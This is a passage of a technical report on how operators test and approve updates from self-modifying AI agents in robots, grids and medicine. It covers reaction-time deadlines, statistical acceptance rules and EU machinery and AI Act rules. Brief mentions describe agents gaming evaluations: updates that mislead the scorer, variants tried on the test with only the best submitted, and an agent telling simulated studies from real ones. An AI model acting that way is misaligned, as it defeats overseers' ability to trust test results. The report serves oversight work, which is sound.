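Very few workplaces can keep people 16 m from a robot arm, so the emergency stop can't depend on the model. If a separate sensor and safety controller stop the arm with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a distance of 1.2 m is enough, however long the model takes to respond.

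An update can still make that distance unsafe if it changes how the arm moves. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives an example where the required distance grows from about 1.9 m to 2.9 m. Reacting 60 ms more slowly adds only 0.16 m of this, while weaker braking adds 0.70 m. An agent that learns to carry heavier boxes could therefore need more space even if it reacts just as quickly.

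Stopping time is even harder to establish for humanoid robots, because they have to keep their balance while stopping. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* notes that their stopping time depends on the balance controller and the phase of the step, so engineers have to use the longest time they have measured. If the agent rewrites its balance controller, engineers have to measure the stopping time again.

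The standard does not cover medical uses or the healthcare of a person (ISO, 2025). A hospital can use the same arithmetic to check whether a robot's reaction time is plausible, but it needs a different standard to show that the robot is safe.

### Deadlines in power grids and medicine

When a short circuit occurs on a high-voltage power line, protection equipment typically has to detect it and disconnect the line within about a tenth of a second. A model that takes 5.8 seconds to respond is almost 60 times too slow. But grid operators have minutes to choose which generators to run over the next hour, so the same model could advise them on that.

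Medical deadlines vary as widely. Some defibrillators time their shock to the patient's heartbeat, typically delivering it within about 60 ms of the peak of the heart's electrical signal, because a mistimed shock can cause a more dangerous rhythm. A mechanism to prevent the lunges in Ng and colleagues' endoscope trials would have had to act within about 150 ms. An agent that helps a doctor interpret a routine scan can take minutes.

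The approver needs a deadline for each function the agent can influence, rather than one latency limit for the whole grid or hospital agent. Each deadline should come from the grid's protection study or the device's specification, and the approver also needs a description of what happens if the agent misses it.

### Ways to meet a deadline

#### A fast controller under a slow model

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports that the controllers that keep a robot balanced and its joints on course typically update every 1 to 20 ms. But GPT-6 Astra took 18.56 seconds per call when it issued a robot's actions directly. The most common solution is to let a slow model choose goals while a fast controller carries them out. The paper also proposes a separate monitor that watches for urgent events, such as a person entering the workspace, and can stop the robot without waiting for the model.

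With this arrangement, the agent acts without understanding the situation at that moment. The fast controller may efficiently pursue a goal that no longer makes sense, and the monitor reacts only to events that its designers prepared it for. Goals should therefore remain valid when the scene shifts a little. For example, "place the cup on the shelf" is safer than a fixed set of joint angles. If the model changes its plan, the software also has to confirm that the old movement has stopped before starting a new one, because a request to cancel doesn't stop a motor by itself.

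This division suits self-modifying agents well, because the fast controller, like a runtime guard, can stay fixed while the agent revises the slower parts.

#### Fewer calls

An agent can also plan several actions in one call. In RT-SAFE, the model Inkling took 26 seconds per response, about four times as long as GPT-6 Astra. It tended to choose long moves, needed the fewest decisions and had about as many collisions as Astra. However, planning several actions at once means the robot acts for longer without checking its surroundings, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

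Frequent checks don't always help. Dong and colleagues describe a test on RoboDojo in which a large model reviewed the actions of a smaller robot model. Reviewing every fourth action instead of every action meant processing almost two-thirds less text and image data, and the success rate rose.

#### Smaller or closer models

A small model can respond much faster. *TurboVLA* (2026) presents a robot model that runs 32 times a second on one consumer graphics card. Its developers trained it for tests on a real robot with 65 human demonstrations of each of four tasks, such as stacking bowls. Small models usually give up some general ability, so an update that replaces a large model with a small one calls for a full set of new tests.

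Moving a model closer to the robot avoids that loss but requires suitable hardware on site. Wen and colleagues compared ways of running the same model on the moving-plate task, with the plate now moving at 0.075 m/s, and chose the best timing scheme for each. The robot succeeded in 95.0% of attempts with a nearby server (38 ms latency) and in 41.5% with a slow cloud connection (218 ms latency).

Training can also prepare a model for a delay. Xu and colleagues trained a small model for RT-SAFE with a fixed delay of 3 seconds, first on an expert program's runs and then on the model's own. Training reduced its collisions at that delay from 17.8 to 2.0 per 100 m. The test covered only 16 tasks, each run twice in the least crowded setting, and doesn't show how the model would perform if the delay changed.

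#### Moving while the model computes

A robot can carry out the rest of its previous plan while the model prepares the next one. Wen and colleagues simulated a robot dropping a package into a moving basket with a latency of 200 ms. Moving during the computation raised the success rate from 48.5% to 81.5% with the model π0.5, but only from 30% to 32% with GR00T N1.7. In the moving plate task, this method sometimes worsened GR00T's performance. The robot avoids pauses but acts on old information, which affects some models more than others. An update to the model's weights may therefore change which timing scheme works best.

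#### Fallbacks prepared in advance

Dong and colleagues point out that research papers rarely specify what a robot does while its model reasons. It might hold its position, continue the last command or retreat. One remedy is to keep a safe response ready at all times, so the robot can use it as soon as the timer runs out.

Such a fallback reduces output, since the arm loses a pick whenever it stops early. The fallback also has to work in whatever situation the agent is in. Even holding still is dangerous if the box is pressing on someone's hand. An update that leads the agent into new situations can make a tested fallback unsafe, so engineers have to test the fallback in those situations too.

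### Timing tests after an update

The candidate should be tested against its deadlines on the hardware and network it will use at work, with its surroundings changing while it decides. Dong and colleagues recommend reporting whether the simulator pauses, how long each decision and each run takes, and how old each observation is by the time the action based on it takes effect. An approver should also ask how long the slowest decisions took and how often the agent ran out of time.

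An agent's response time can change without any update to the agent. The response times in RT-SAFE include time added by the services through which Xu and colleagues accessed the models, and a busy provider or a new network route can slow an agent that passed its test the week before. The operator therefore has to keep measuring latency between updates, and should set in advance the latency at which the agent loses permission to act.

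## Setting a rule for accepting one update after another

An operator needs an acceptance rule, fixed in advance, for deciding from test results whether to keep an update. A self-modifying agent may propose updates every week or every hour, so the rule has to work over a long series of decisions, in which rare mistakes become likely and small losses add up. Most of the rules proposed so far come from statisticians and AI researchers, not from law or technical standards.

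### Deciding on a single update

The warehouse arm's candidate fixed 30 simulated tasks and broke 10. The other 460 tasks came out the same with both versions, so they don't help show which is better. If the versions were equally good, each of the 40 changed tasks would be as likely to be fixed as broken, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10, in either direction, would be about 0.002. This is the p-value of a two-sided sign test. The one-sided p-value, which counts only splits in the candidate's favour, is about 0.001.

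A confidence interval shows how large the gain might be. If the candidate fixes $f$ tasks and breaks $b$ out of $n$, the estimated gain and its standard error are

$$\hat g = \frac{f-b}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{f+b}{n^2} - \frac{(f-b)^2}{n^3}}.$$

Here the gain is 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 1.5 to 6.5, so the candidate is almost certainly better at completing simulated picks.

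The 10 broken tasks still need their own safety review because one of them may be stopping when a hand enters the workspace, while the 30 fixed tasks may involve awkwardly placed boxes. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), which concerns agents that handle credit decisions, requires a candidate to show a significant improvement and also to break at most 0.5% of the cases that the current version gets right. The warehouse candidate would fail because it broke 10 of 450, or 2.2%.

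The limit is above zero because an agent's output varies from run to run, so almost any change will break a few cases by chance. The warehouse operator can rerun each broken task several times with both versions to see which failures persist.

#### Showing that safety has not got worse

Suppose 100 of the 500 tasks involve a person within the arm's reach, and the candidate fixed 2 of these and broke 4. The difference is not significant (sign test, p = 0.69), but this is weak evidence of safety because a test this small would probably miss a real deterioration.

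A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The operator first chooses a margin, the largest loss they will tolerate, and accepts the candidate only if the data rule out a larger loss. With a margin of 2 points, the lower confidence bound on the change must be above −2. In this example the estimated change is −2 points and the one-sided 95% lower bound is about −6, so the candidate fails.

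A candidate that is exactly as safe as the current version but changes the outcome of 6% of tasks needs many more tasks to pass, about 930 for an 80% chance. Halving the margin would quadruple that number. The margin depends on how much harm a failure could do, so statistics can't determine it. The operator also needs an absolute limit, because being no worse than the current version isn't good enough if that version already hurts people too often.

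*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) combines these ideas. A candidate has to improve at least one main objective by a worthwhile amount, be non-inferior on every protected capability, and pass mandatory checks, such as limits on which tools it may use. A high task score can't make up for a failure elsewhere. Lonkar also compares the automatic scorer with a more trusted evaluation for each candidate, because an update may change the agent's output in a way that misleads the scorer. Lonkar tested the statistics only in simulation, not on a working agent.

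For the arm, the protected capabilities would include avoiding contact with people, keeping hold of loads and stopping on command, each with its own test. The operator can add tests without making each one stricter, because a candidate that is unsafe in one respect can be accepted only if it passes the test for that hazard. However, adding tests also causes more safe candidates to be rejected. If a safe candidate has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only a 35% chance of passing all ten.

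### Sharing an error budget among many updates

A test that wrongly passes 5% of harmful candidates may sound strict. But if an agent proposes fifty harmful candidates and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92.$$

The usual remedy relies on the union bound, by which the probability of at least one error is no greater than the sum of their individual probabilities, whether or not the errors are independent. An operator who wants at most a 5% chance of wrongly accepting any update in fifty tests can therefore allow each test an error probability of 0.05/50 = 0.001.

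An agent that keeps updating has no fiftieth and final test. The operator can instead let the allowance shrink, for example by giving test $k$

$$\alpha_k = 0.05 \times \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}.$$

Since $1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots = \frac{\pi^2}{6}$, these allowances never add up to more than 0.05, however long the agent runs. The table applies them to a one-sided sign test in which 40 tasks change outcome, as they did for the warehouse candidate.

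| Test number | Allowed error probability | Fixed and broken tasks needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 27 and 13 |
| 5 | 0.0012 | 30 and 10 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 32 and 8 |
| 50 | 0.000012 | 34 and 6 |
| 500 | 0.00000012 | 36 and 4 |

The warehouse candidate would pass as the agent's fifth proposal but fail as its sixth, because the chance of getting such a result by luck grows with the number of candidates tested. The count also has to include rejected candidates, so an agent that tries a hundred variants on the test and submits only the best has used a hundred tests.

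#### Looking at results early

An ordinary sign test also requires the operator to fix the number of tasks in advance. An operator who keeps adding tasks until the candidate passes will accept useless candidates too often. An anytime-valid test stays reliable however often the operator checks the results.

*PACE* (2026) proposes such a test for self-modifying agents. It works like a series of bets, starting with €1. Whenever the two versions differ on a task, half of the current money is staked on the candidate, so the total grows by half if the candidate wins and falls by half if it loses. If the candidate is no better than the current version, the bets have no expected profit, and the chance of ever reaching €20 is at most 1 in 20. Reaching €20 is therefore evidence at the 5% level that the candidate is better.

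With 30 wins and 10 losses, the bettor ends with €187, which corresponds to an error probability of about 0.005. The sign test gave 0.001 for the same data, so the freedom to stop at any time weakens the evidence.

### Why reusing a test breaks the arithmetic

These calculations assume that the test tasks did not influence the candidate. That assumption soon fails if the arm faces the same 500 tasks every week. An accepted change may be partly a real improvement and partly a lucky match to those tasks, and the next candidate builds on both. An agent could eventually learn the right response to all 500 tasks and still fail on new ones.

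Choosing among several candidates adds another bias. If eight equally good candidates are tested, the one with the highest score was probably lucky. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) compares several acceptance rules, including one that picks the best candidate on half the tasks and accepts it only if it beats the current version on the other half. It also notes that PACE's error level holds only for one fixed candidate on fresh tasks.

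Hiding the scores from the agent helps but doesn't solve the problem, because each acceptance or rejection still reveals something about the test. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) address this in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* with a method called REUSE. The agent learns nothing about the test except which candidates were accepted, so each sequence of decisions leads it to one particular candidate. If it proposes one candidate per round and has had five accepted by round 50, there are about 1.9 million possible sequences. REUSE divides the error budget among all the candidates these sequences could lead to, so the guarantee holds whichever sequence occurs.

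This takes a lot of data. With a total budget of 5%, the allowance at that point is about 2 in 10 trillion. Even if the warehouse candidate had fixed all 40 of the changed tasks and broken none, the p-value would be about four times the allowance, so 500 tasks are far too few for a year of weekly reuse.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on programs that predict the type of forest on a piece of land. A language model proposed up to eight changes per round for 200 rounds, and each rule reused the same 2,000 test cases. The table shows 30 runs per rule. A false acceptance is an accepted update that brought no gain on 50,000 separate cases.

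| Acceptance rule | Updates accepted per run | False acceptances in 30 runs | Final gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| 5% test for each candidate | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Error budget split evenly | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

Splitting the budget evenly prevented false acceptances but missed two-thirds of the possible gain. REUSE avoided this loss, probably because it uses more of its budget early. With the same total budget, it allots each first-round candidate 50 times as much as an even split does, and large improvements are easiest to find at the start. With 10,000 test cases, the even split did much better, gaining 6.90 points.

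Taking the highest score did as well as REUSE in the end, although almost a fifth of the updates it accepted were useless or harmful. A later improvement can make up for such mistakes in a forest classifier, but a robot might have worked near people with each of those versions before a better one replaced it.

Fresh test tasks avoid the problem of reuse, but *PACE* argues that agents rarely have a steady supply of them. The supply depends on the setting. A warehouse simulator can generate new arrangements of boxes every week, while a hospital has to wait for new patients whose outcomes it can check. Fresh tasks also make scores from different weeks harder to compare. Zhou and colleagues recommend retesting the earlier versions whenever the test changes, or comparing all versions on a fixed subset of tasks.

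### Bio-creep

A non-inferiority test allows a small loss, so losses can add up when each candidate is compared only with the one before it. A robot arm that starts with a 90% success rate and loses 2 points in each of ten updates ends at 70%, even though every update stayed within a 2-point margin. Drug researchers call this bio-creep, and it can happen when each new drug is allowed to be slightly worse than the last one approved.

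Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the problem for diagnostic software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had just proposed letting makers change such software under a protocol approved in advance, but had not specified how the protocol should decide which changes to accept. In their framework, an update is acceptable if it is non-inferior on every measure and better on at least one. They compared six policies:

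- Blind approves every update.
- Fixed approves none.
- Reset compares each update with the latest approved version.
- Baseline compares each update with the original version.
- BAC (for "bad approval count") compares each update with every version approved so far, and limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of time.
- BABR (for "bad approval and benchmark ratios") makes similar comparisons but earns back some of its error budget whenever a new version proves clearly better.

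In a simulation, each of a maker's updates worsened either sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software detects) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) and slightly improved the other, alternating between the two. The margin was 5 points. Both measures fell from about 79% to 72% under Reset but stayed at about 78% under Baseline, BAC and BABR.

Comparing every update with the original version has a different weakness, because an agent that has improved a lot can lose most of that improvement and still pass. In a second simulation, updates first improved the software from 70% on both measures, then alternated between phases of decline and recovery. The final version reached 80% under Reset, BAC and BABR but only 75% under Baseline.

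Strict policies were slower to adopt good updates. When every update improved both measures by 4 points, sensitivity averaged 79% over the simulated period under Blind and 75% under BAC, compared with 68% for software that never changed. BAC achieved about two-thirds of the gain achieved by Blind.

An operator can also combine the comparisons, as Lonkar does, by requiring each update to improve on the current version and be non-inferior to a fixed reference. The reference will eventually go out of date. Lonkar then requires a direct test of the new reference against the old one, and shows how the permitted losses add up along the chain of references. Ten changes of reference could still add up to the 20-point loss, but with a change every two years, that would take twenty years instead of ten weeks.

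#### When patients or conditions change

The guarantees of BAC and BABR assume that the patient population and the source of data stay constant. Feng and colleagues also simulated conditions in which the better of two versions kept changing. Bad updates then looked good at certain moments, and BAC approved some of them. The final version's sensitivity was 63%, compared with 77% for the original software, so updating was worse than leaving the system alone.

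A fixed model can get worse as patients and clinical practice change, so locking the software isn't always safer. In later work, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposes a policy that learns how readily to approve updates. It runs many approval strategies side by side, from cautious to optimistic, and gives more weight to those that have done well on recent patients. It can also abstain and leave the prediction to someone else, which carries a fixed penalty. In simulations and on real data, the policy abstained more when performance often dropped and approved updates quickly when conditions were stable.

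Feng proves that the average loss stays below the loss assigned to abstaining plus a small margin, if conditions change by no more than a known amount at each step. This limit applies to the average over the whole period, so losses in a single month can exceed it. The policy also needs correct diagnoses for a sample of patients at every step, and someone must be able to take over when it abstains. These requirements are realistic for software that flags suspicious scans, but much less so for a controller that must act within a second.

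### Acceptance rules on robots

Recent robot experiments use simpler rules. In *Scale and Selection* (Wei, Tan and colleagues, 2026), one coding agent controlled a simulated robot arm while a second rewrote the first agent's instructions, tools and control rules. Under the paper's champion-challenger rule, a new version replaced the current one only if it completed more of the same 100 practice runs. After 30 rounds, success on different tasks had risen from 51% to 67%.

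The rule rejected 22 of the 30 proposals and, though crude, worked much better than having no rule. When the researchers accepted every proposal, success on the practice runs rose from 42% to 47% and then fell to 34% by the eighth round.

The number of practice runs mattered as much as the rule. With only ten runs per round, the final version succeeded in 70% of the practice runs but 54% of the runs on new tasks. With five, where one lucky run changes the score by 20 points, it ended up at 47%, below the starting point.

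The gain of 16 points is uncertain because each figure comes from only 100 test runs. If the two sets of runs are independent, the 95% interval is roughly 3 to 29 points. The researchers also ran only one series of updates for each number of practice runs. The rule also keeps the score that a version received when it was accepted. A version with a luckily high score can therefore block better successors until one of them also gets a lucky score, unless the operator retests the accepted version.

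Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment*, tested a more elaborate rule in a system called Robo-COP. A language model directs the robot and can either use scripted movements or call a trained robot model. Robo-COP retrains that model on successful parts of its own work, then tries the new version on its next tasks while keeping the old one as a backup. It adopts the new version only if:

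- overall task success has not fallen by more than a set tolerance
- skills gained in earlier updates have not become less reliable by more than a set tolerance
- a reviewing language model confirms that the skills it was meant to improve are working.

If the robot has used the new version too rarely to judge it, Robo-COP discards it.

Across ten simulated tasks, Robo-COP succeeded in 73.8% of test runs. A system that retrained on a fixed schedule and adopted every new version succeeded in 65.8%, barely more than the 64.8% for a system that never retrained its robot model. On three tasks with a real robot, the success rate rose from 38.3% without retraining to 50.0% with Robo-COP.

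The fixed-schedule system differed from Robo-COP in both when it trained and which updates it accepted, so the acceptance check may not account for the whole 8-point advantage. Each system also had only one learning run per task. The first two checks compare the new version with the current one and tolerate small losses, which can accumulate over successive updates (bio-creep). The trial takes place during real work, so the robot has to use the candidate before anyone has accepted it. A trial near people needs its own permission and limits.

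### Guarantees that last as long as the agent

*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) offers a guarantee that covers every update an agent will ever make. The agents analyse data and decide, for example, whether a generic drug delivers its active substance to the body in the same way as the original. The guarantee is meant to limit the risk of approving a generic that doesn't.

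Their method, continual validation, freezes each proposed version and then simulates new studies in which the correct answer is no. It counts how often the version wrongly answers yes and calculates an upper confidence bound on that rate for each kind of study. The version goes into use only if every bound is below a fixed limit. For update $r$, the permitted probability that a bound is wrong is

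$$\delta_r = \frac{6(\delta - \delta_0)}{\pi^2 r^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the error budget for the agent's whole lifetime and $\delta_0$ is a part of it reserved for checking the standard analysis that serves as a reference. In their experiments, $\delta$ was 0.5% and the limit on wrong approvals was 4.52%. The probability of ever using a version that exceeds the limit in the simulated kinds of study is then at most 0.5%, however many updates the agent proposes and however it chooses them.

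This avoids bio-creep because every version must meet the same absolute limit, and it avoids test-set reuse because the simulated studies are created only after each version is frozen.

In 20 runs of ten updates each, no drug-study agent under continual validation exceeded the limit. Without validation, the rate of wrong approvals reached 9.8%. The validated agents had 82% of the statistical power of an ideal rule that knew each version's error rate. Statistical power here is the ability to recognise drugs that really are equivalent. Agents that decided whether to launch a new feature in a shopping app reached 96% of the ideal rule's power.

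The same experiments show the danger of testing only for improvement. One rule accepted any update that demonstrably increased the shopping agent's ability to recognise useful features. An agent that approves more features overall will catch more of the useful ones, so it can pass this test while also approving more useless ones. In the worst case, the rule accepted a version that would launch a useless feature 82% of the time.

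The guarantee covers only the kinds of study that the researchers simulated, and it assumes that the agent can't tell simulated studies from real ones. Outside the simulated conditions, the drug-study agents stayed at or below a 5% error rate in at least 666 of 690 further scenarios, and the worst rate was 5.8%.

The method needs only a valid upper bound on some risk, so the warehouse operator could use it to limit how often the arm enters a person's space in simulation. With a limit of 1% and a lifetime error budget of 5%, the first update would need 348 simulated runs without such an event, and the fiftieth would need 1,127. The shrinking error budget is practical where simulation takes little time and computing power. But a 1% limit is far too lenient for injuries, and much lower limits would require far more runs because of the rare-event bounds that apply to any count of harmless trials.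 The guarantee also depends on the simulator reproducing the hazard.

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, describes a gate for agents that edit their own instructions and working limits. It runs the current and proposed versions on the same tasks and calculates a lower bound on the gain, which remains valid however often someone looks at the results. It then lowers this bound in case the update changes the situations the agent meets. Each successive edit gets a smaller share of a total error budget, and the gate keeps the current version when the evidence is too weak.

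The statistical components of Sengupta's gate have proofs, but Sengupta acknowledges that nobody has proved the combination safe when the agent proposes its own edits, and that the gate may refuse updates indefinitely. Sengupta left the gate out of the live coding experiments because it took too long to run, so the improvements reported there are not evidence about the gate. The gate also compares each edit with the current version and can tolerate a small loss, so bio-creep remains possible unless the operator sets that tolerance to zero or adds a fixed reference.

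### How strict the rule should be

A stricter rule accepts fewer bad updates but also rejects more good ones. The cost of physical trials makes this tradeoff worse because, as Luo and colleagues note, an improvement has to produce a benefit within a few of them. If a rule requires thousands of real picks, testing an update may cost more than the update is worth.

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) shows that an agent already close to a perfect score can't pass a rule that reliably enforces a minimum gain. If the warehouse operator requires at least 2 points per update, an arm at 90% can have at most five more updates accepted on that measure. After that, the operator needs another reason to accept an update, such as faster responses or fewer near misses.

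Operators can reject fewer good updates without accepting more bad ones by letting the agent compare its ideas on practice tasks and submit only the best one for the official test. This uses up one test instead of many. They can also combine several small changes into one candidate, since a large gain is easier to detect, though a failure is then harder to trace. Feng and colleagues suggest using an automatic rule for routine updates and having experts do a full review every couple of years.

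The operator can also be stricter about hazards than about performance, because a useless update mainly wastes time while a dangerous one can injure someone. The warehouse operator might use a 5% test for picking performance, but give each hazard an absolute limit, a fixed reference version and an error budget for the arm's lifetime. The current candidate would pass the performance test with a p-value of 0.001. It would fail on tasks near people, where the data can't rule out a loss of 6 points. The agent could submit a repaired version, which the operator would evaluate on fresh tasks and count as the next test.

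## Getting approval for robots and other machines that change themselves

An update that passes the operator's own acceptance rule may still be unlawful to use. In the European Union, the maker of the warehouse arm must first show, through a conformity assessment, that the arm meets the legal safety requirements. Some later changes require a new assessment.

The main law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. A company that builds a machine for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so a warehouse operator that develops its own robot arm has the same duties as a robot maker. The regulation exempts machinery specially built for research and temporary use in laboratories.

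### Which machines need an outside assessor

Makers of most machinery carry out the assessment themselves. Annex I of the regulation lists the exceptions. The two that concern AI are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring ..." and machines whose embedded systems have such behaviour. Makers of these products have to use a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products.

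A safety function reduces or eliminates a risk, for example by stopping a robot arm when someone steps too close. A safety component is sold separately to perform such a function, and it can be entirely software. If the system that performs the function is built into the arm, the notified body assesses only that system, not the whole machine.

The AI categories apply only if the system's behaviour evolves, machine learning is involved, and the system ensures a safety function. For the warehouse arm, this gives the following results:

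| System on the arm | Notified body needed under the AI categories? |
|---|---|
| Camera system that detects people and keeps retraining itself | Yes |
| Speed limiter whose code a language-model agent rewrites | Probably |
| Camera system that detects people, trained once and then frozen | Open to dispute |
| Fixed program that stops the arm when someone crosses a light beam | No |
| Agent that learns which box to pick next | No, unless people's safety depends on it |

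The speed limiter's status is uncertain because its new code may be an ordinary list of rules. But a machine-learning model wrote that code, so the limiter's behaviour still evolves through machine learning.

The maker can choose among three procedures. In a type examination, the notified body examines a design, and the maker ensures that each machine matches it. Under full quality assurance, the notified body assesses and monitors the maker's system for designing, building and testing machines. In unit verification, the notified body examines an individual machine. Full quality assurance probably suits machines that are updated often best, because the other two procedures certify a particular design or machine that the next update may change.

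### Whether a frozen model counts

Many makers train a model once and then freeze it. The testing company Intertek (2025) notes that most machine-learning systems in use work this way. If these frozen models count as self-evolving, far more safety systems will need assessment by a notified body.

The argument against counting frozen models as "self-evolving" is that they don't change themselves. A frozen model will process the same image next year exactly as it does today. In the regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, the European Union excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving" from the rules on outside assessment. A model that can no longer learn seems to fit that description.

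But the same recital describes the excluded software as "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", which is an odd description of a neural network that learned its behaviour from data. Another recital justifies outside assessment by citing dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity, all of which a frozen network can have. Intertek favours this wider reading, which depends on what a system can do rather than when it learns. Its *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* says that even pre-trained models may count if they adapt their behaviour during operation. Intertek sells assessments, so it has a commercial interest in the wider reading.

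The narrow reading fits the legal wording better, while the wide one fits the reasons behind it. The European Commission is preparing a non-binding guide to the regulation. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that four chapters were available by 11 November 2026, but that the editorial group had not fully agreed on the text about AI safety functions. Sheet CNB/M/00.513 in the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) covers both AI categories, and makers can ask their notified body about it. Four manufacturers' associations asked to postpone these categories, according to IBF Solutions, but the amendment of July 2026 left their starting date unchanged.

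The maker of a self-modifying agent can't easily avoid outside assessment by freezing the agent's safety model between updates. The product still changes itself, even if each version stays fixed for a week. The maker has a better argument if the agent works in a development laboratory, people test its proposals, and the maker installs the approved version as an ordinary software update. The machine in the warehouse then can't change itself, and whether it needs a notified body depends on how the rules treat frozen models.

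### Requirements for all self-evolving machines

The safety requirements in Annex III apply whether or not the maker needs a notified body. Several of them cover any machine with self-evolving "behaviour or logic" that can operate with some autonomy, even if the part that evolves has no safety function. They therefore cover an agent that only plans picks:

- The maker's risk assessment has to include foreseeable hazards from the machine's intended evolution.
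- The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- People must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

All machinery must also identify the software it needs for safe operation and collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration. A log must keep a record of each version of the safety software for five years after upload. A self-evolving machine that uses software for its safety functions must also be able to record data on safety-related decisions, and that data must be kept for a year.

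The most important restriction is on the safety functions. The maker sets their limits in the risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning.

A robot can still learn within limits that engineers have tested. Suppose they have shown that its arm stops safely at any speed up to 1 m/s. An agent that chooses speeds between 0.2 and 1 m/s stays within the tested range. If it could also rewrite the code that enforces the limit, the engineers would have to show that no version it might write could be dangerous, which is much harder.

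Makers can usually rely on harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that the European Commission has officially cited. A machine that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. Few of these standards deal with AI. According to the Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), a review of about 670 standards was nearly complete in April, and the Commission planned to restrict citations where a standard didn't cover new requirements such as AI safety. In the meantime, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards, and to consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

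### When an update needs a new assessment

The European Union's Machinery Regulation calls a change a substantial modification if all of the following are true:

- Someone makes it, physically or digitally, after the machine has been sold or put into service.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- Dealing with that risk requires new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

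Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties and must assess the machine again. Private users who modify their own machines for their own use are exempt.

Suppose an unplanned update lets the warehouse arm lift heavier boxes, which makes it slower to stop. If protecting people now requires an extra scanner, and the safety controller has to be changed to use it, the update is a substantial modification. If an engineer only has to enlarge the area that the existing scanner monitors, it probably isn't, because no new device is needed. The arm is still unsafe until the engineer makes that change, so an update that isn't a substantial modification can still be unsafe to use.

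A useful plan for updates specifies which parts of the agent may change, within what limits, and which tests each proposed change must pass. A maker that only declares in advance that "the agent may improve its software" would have a weak case for avoiding new assessments, because the risk assessment has to cover planned updates and nobody can assess the hazards of an unlimited range of changes.

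The regulation is also written for modifications made by a person or company. An agent is neither, so the duties would have to fall on a company, most plausibly the one that lets the agent install its updates. A warehouse operator and a robot maker should settle in their contract who takes on these duties, though the contract can't remove either party's legal duties.

#### The AI Act's approach to change

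Under the EU's AI Act, a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment, and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. The change doesn't have to make new guards necessary, so an update that makes a system less accurate for some people could be substantial under the AI Act but not under the Machinery Regulation.

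For systems that keep learning, Article 43 of the Act exempts changes the provider determined in advance. The technical documentation must describe these changes and how the system will remain compliant. A provider might be able to describe weekly retraining within fixed limits, but would struggle to describe tools the agent hasn't yet invented. Systems that keep learning must also meet Article 15's rule on feedback loops from biased outputs.

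### How the two laws fit together

Since 27 July 2026, most of the EU's AI Act no longer applies directly to high-risk AI in machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a part of the Act where only a few provisions apply. The Commission must now add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation.

| Date | Rules for machinery |
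|---|---|
| Until 19 January 2027 | The 2006 directive applies |
| From 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies, including outside assessment of self-evolving safety systems |
| By 2 August 2028 | The additional requirements for high-risk AI must apply |

Older type-examination certificates remain valid until they expire, but they don't cover new requirements. According to the European Commission, a maker can get a supplementary certificate that covers only AI safety, cybersecurity or both.

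The new requirements have to reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, including the rule on feedback loops. The list doesn't include Article 43, which contains the exemption for predetermined changes. The Commission also can't use its new power to change the definition of substantial modification, because that power covers only Annex III and the definition is in the main text of the Machinery Regulation. Makers of self-modifying machines will therefore probably have to keep relying on the words "foreseen or planned" in that definition.

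The AI Act still determines which AI systems in machinery are high-risk. Besides AI systems that are themselves machinery products, the category covers safety components in machines that require third-party assessment. If frozen models don't need a notified body, which is disputed, many may also be exempt from the requirements due by 2028.

The July amendment also clarified what counts as a safety component under the AI Act. AI used only to automate tasks or improve performance doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A picking agent could therefore count as one if nothing else prevents its mistakes from injuring someone.

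*Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, the German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, says the change for machinery came late and was long contentious. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) says makers should in principle not have to do two separate assessments, but the effect on protection depends on what the Commission writes.

### What the technical standards require

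The main limits on dangerous failures come from two functional safety standards. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems and uses safety integrity levels (SIL). ISO 13849 covers machinery and uses performance levels (PL). For safety functions that operate frequently or continuously, their limits correspond as follows:

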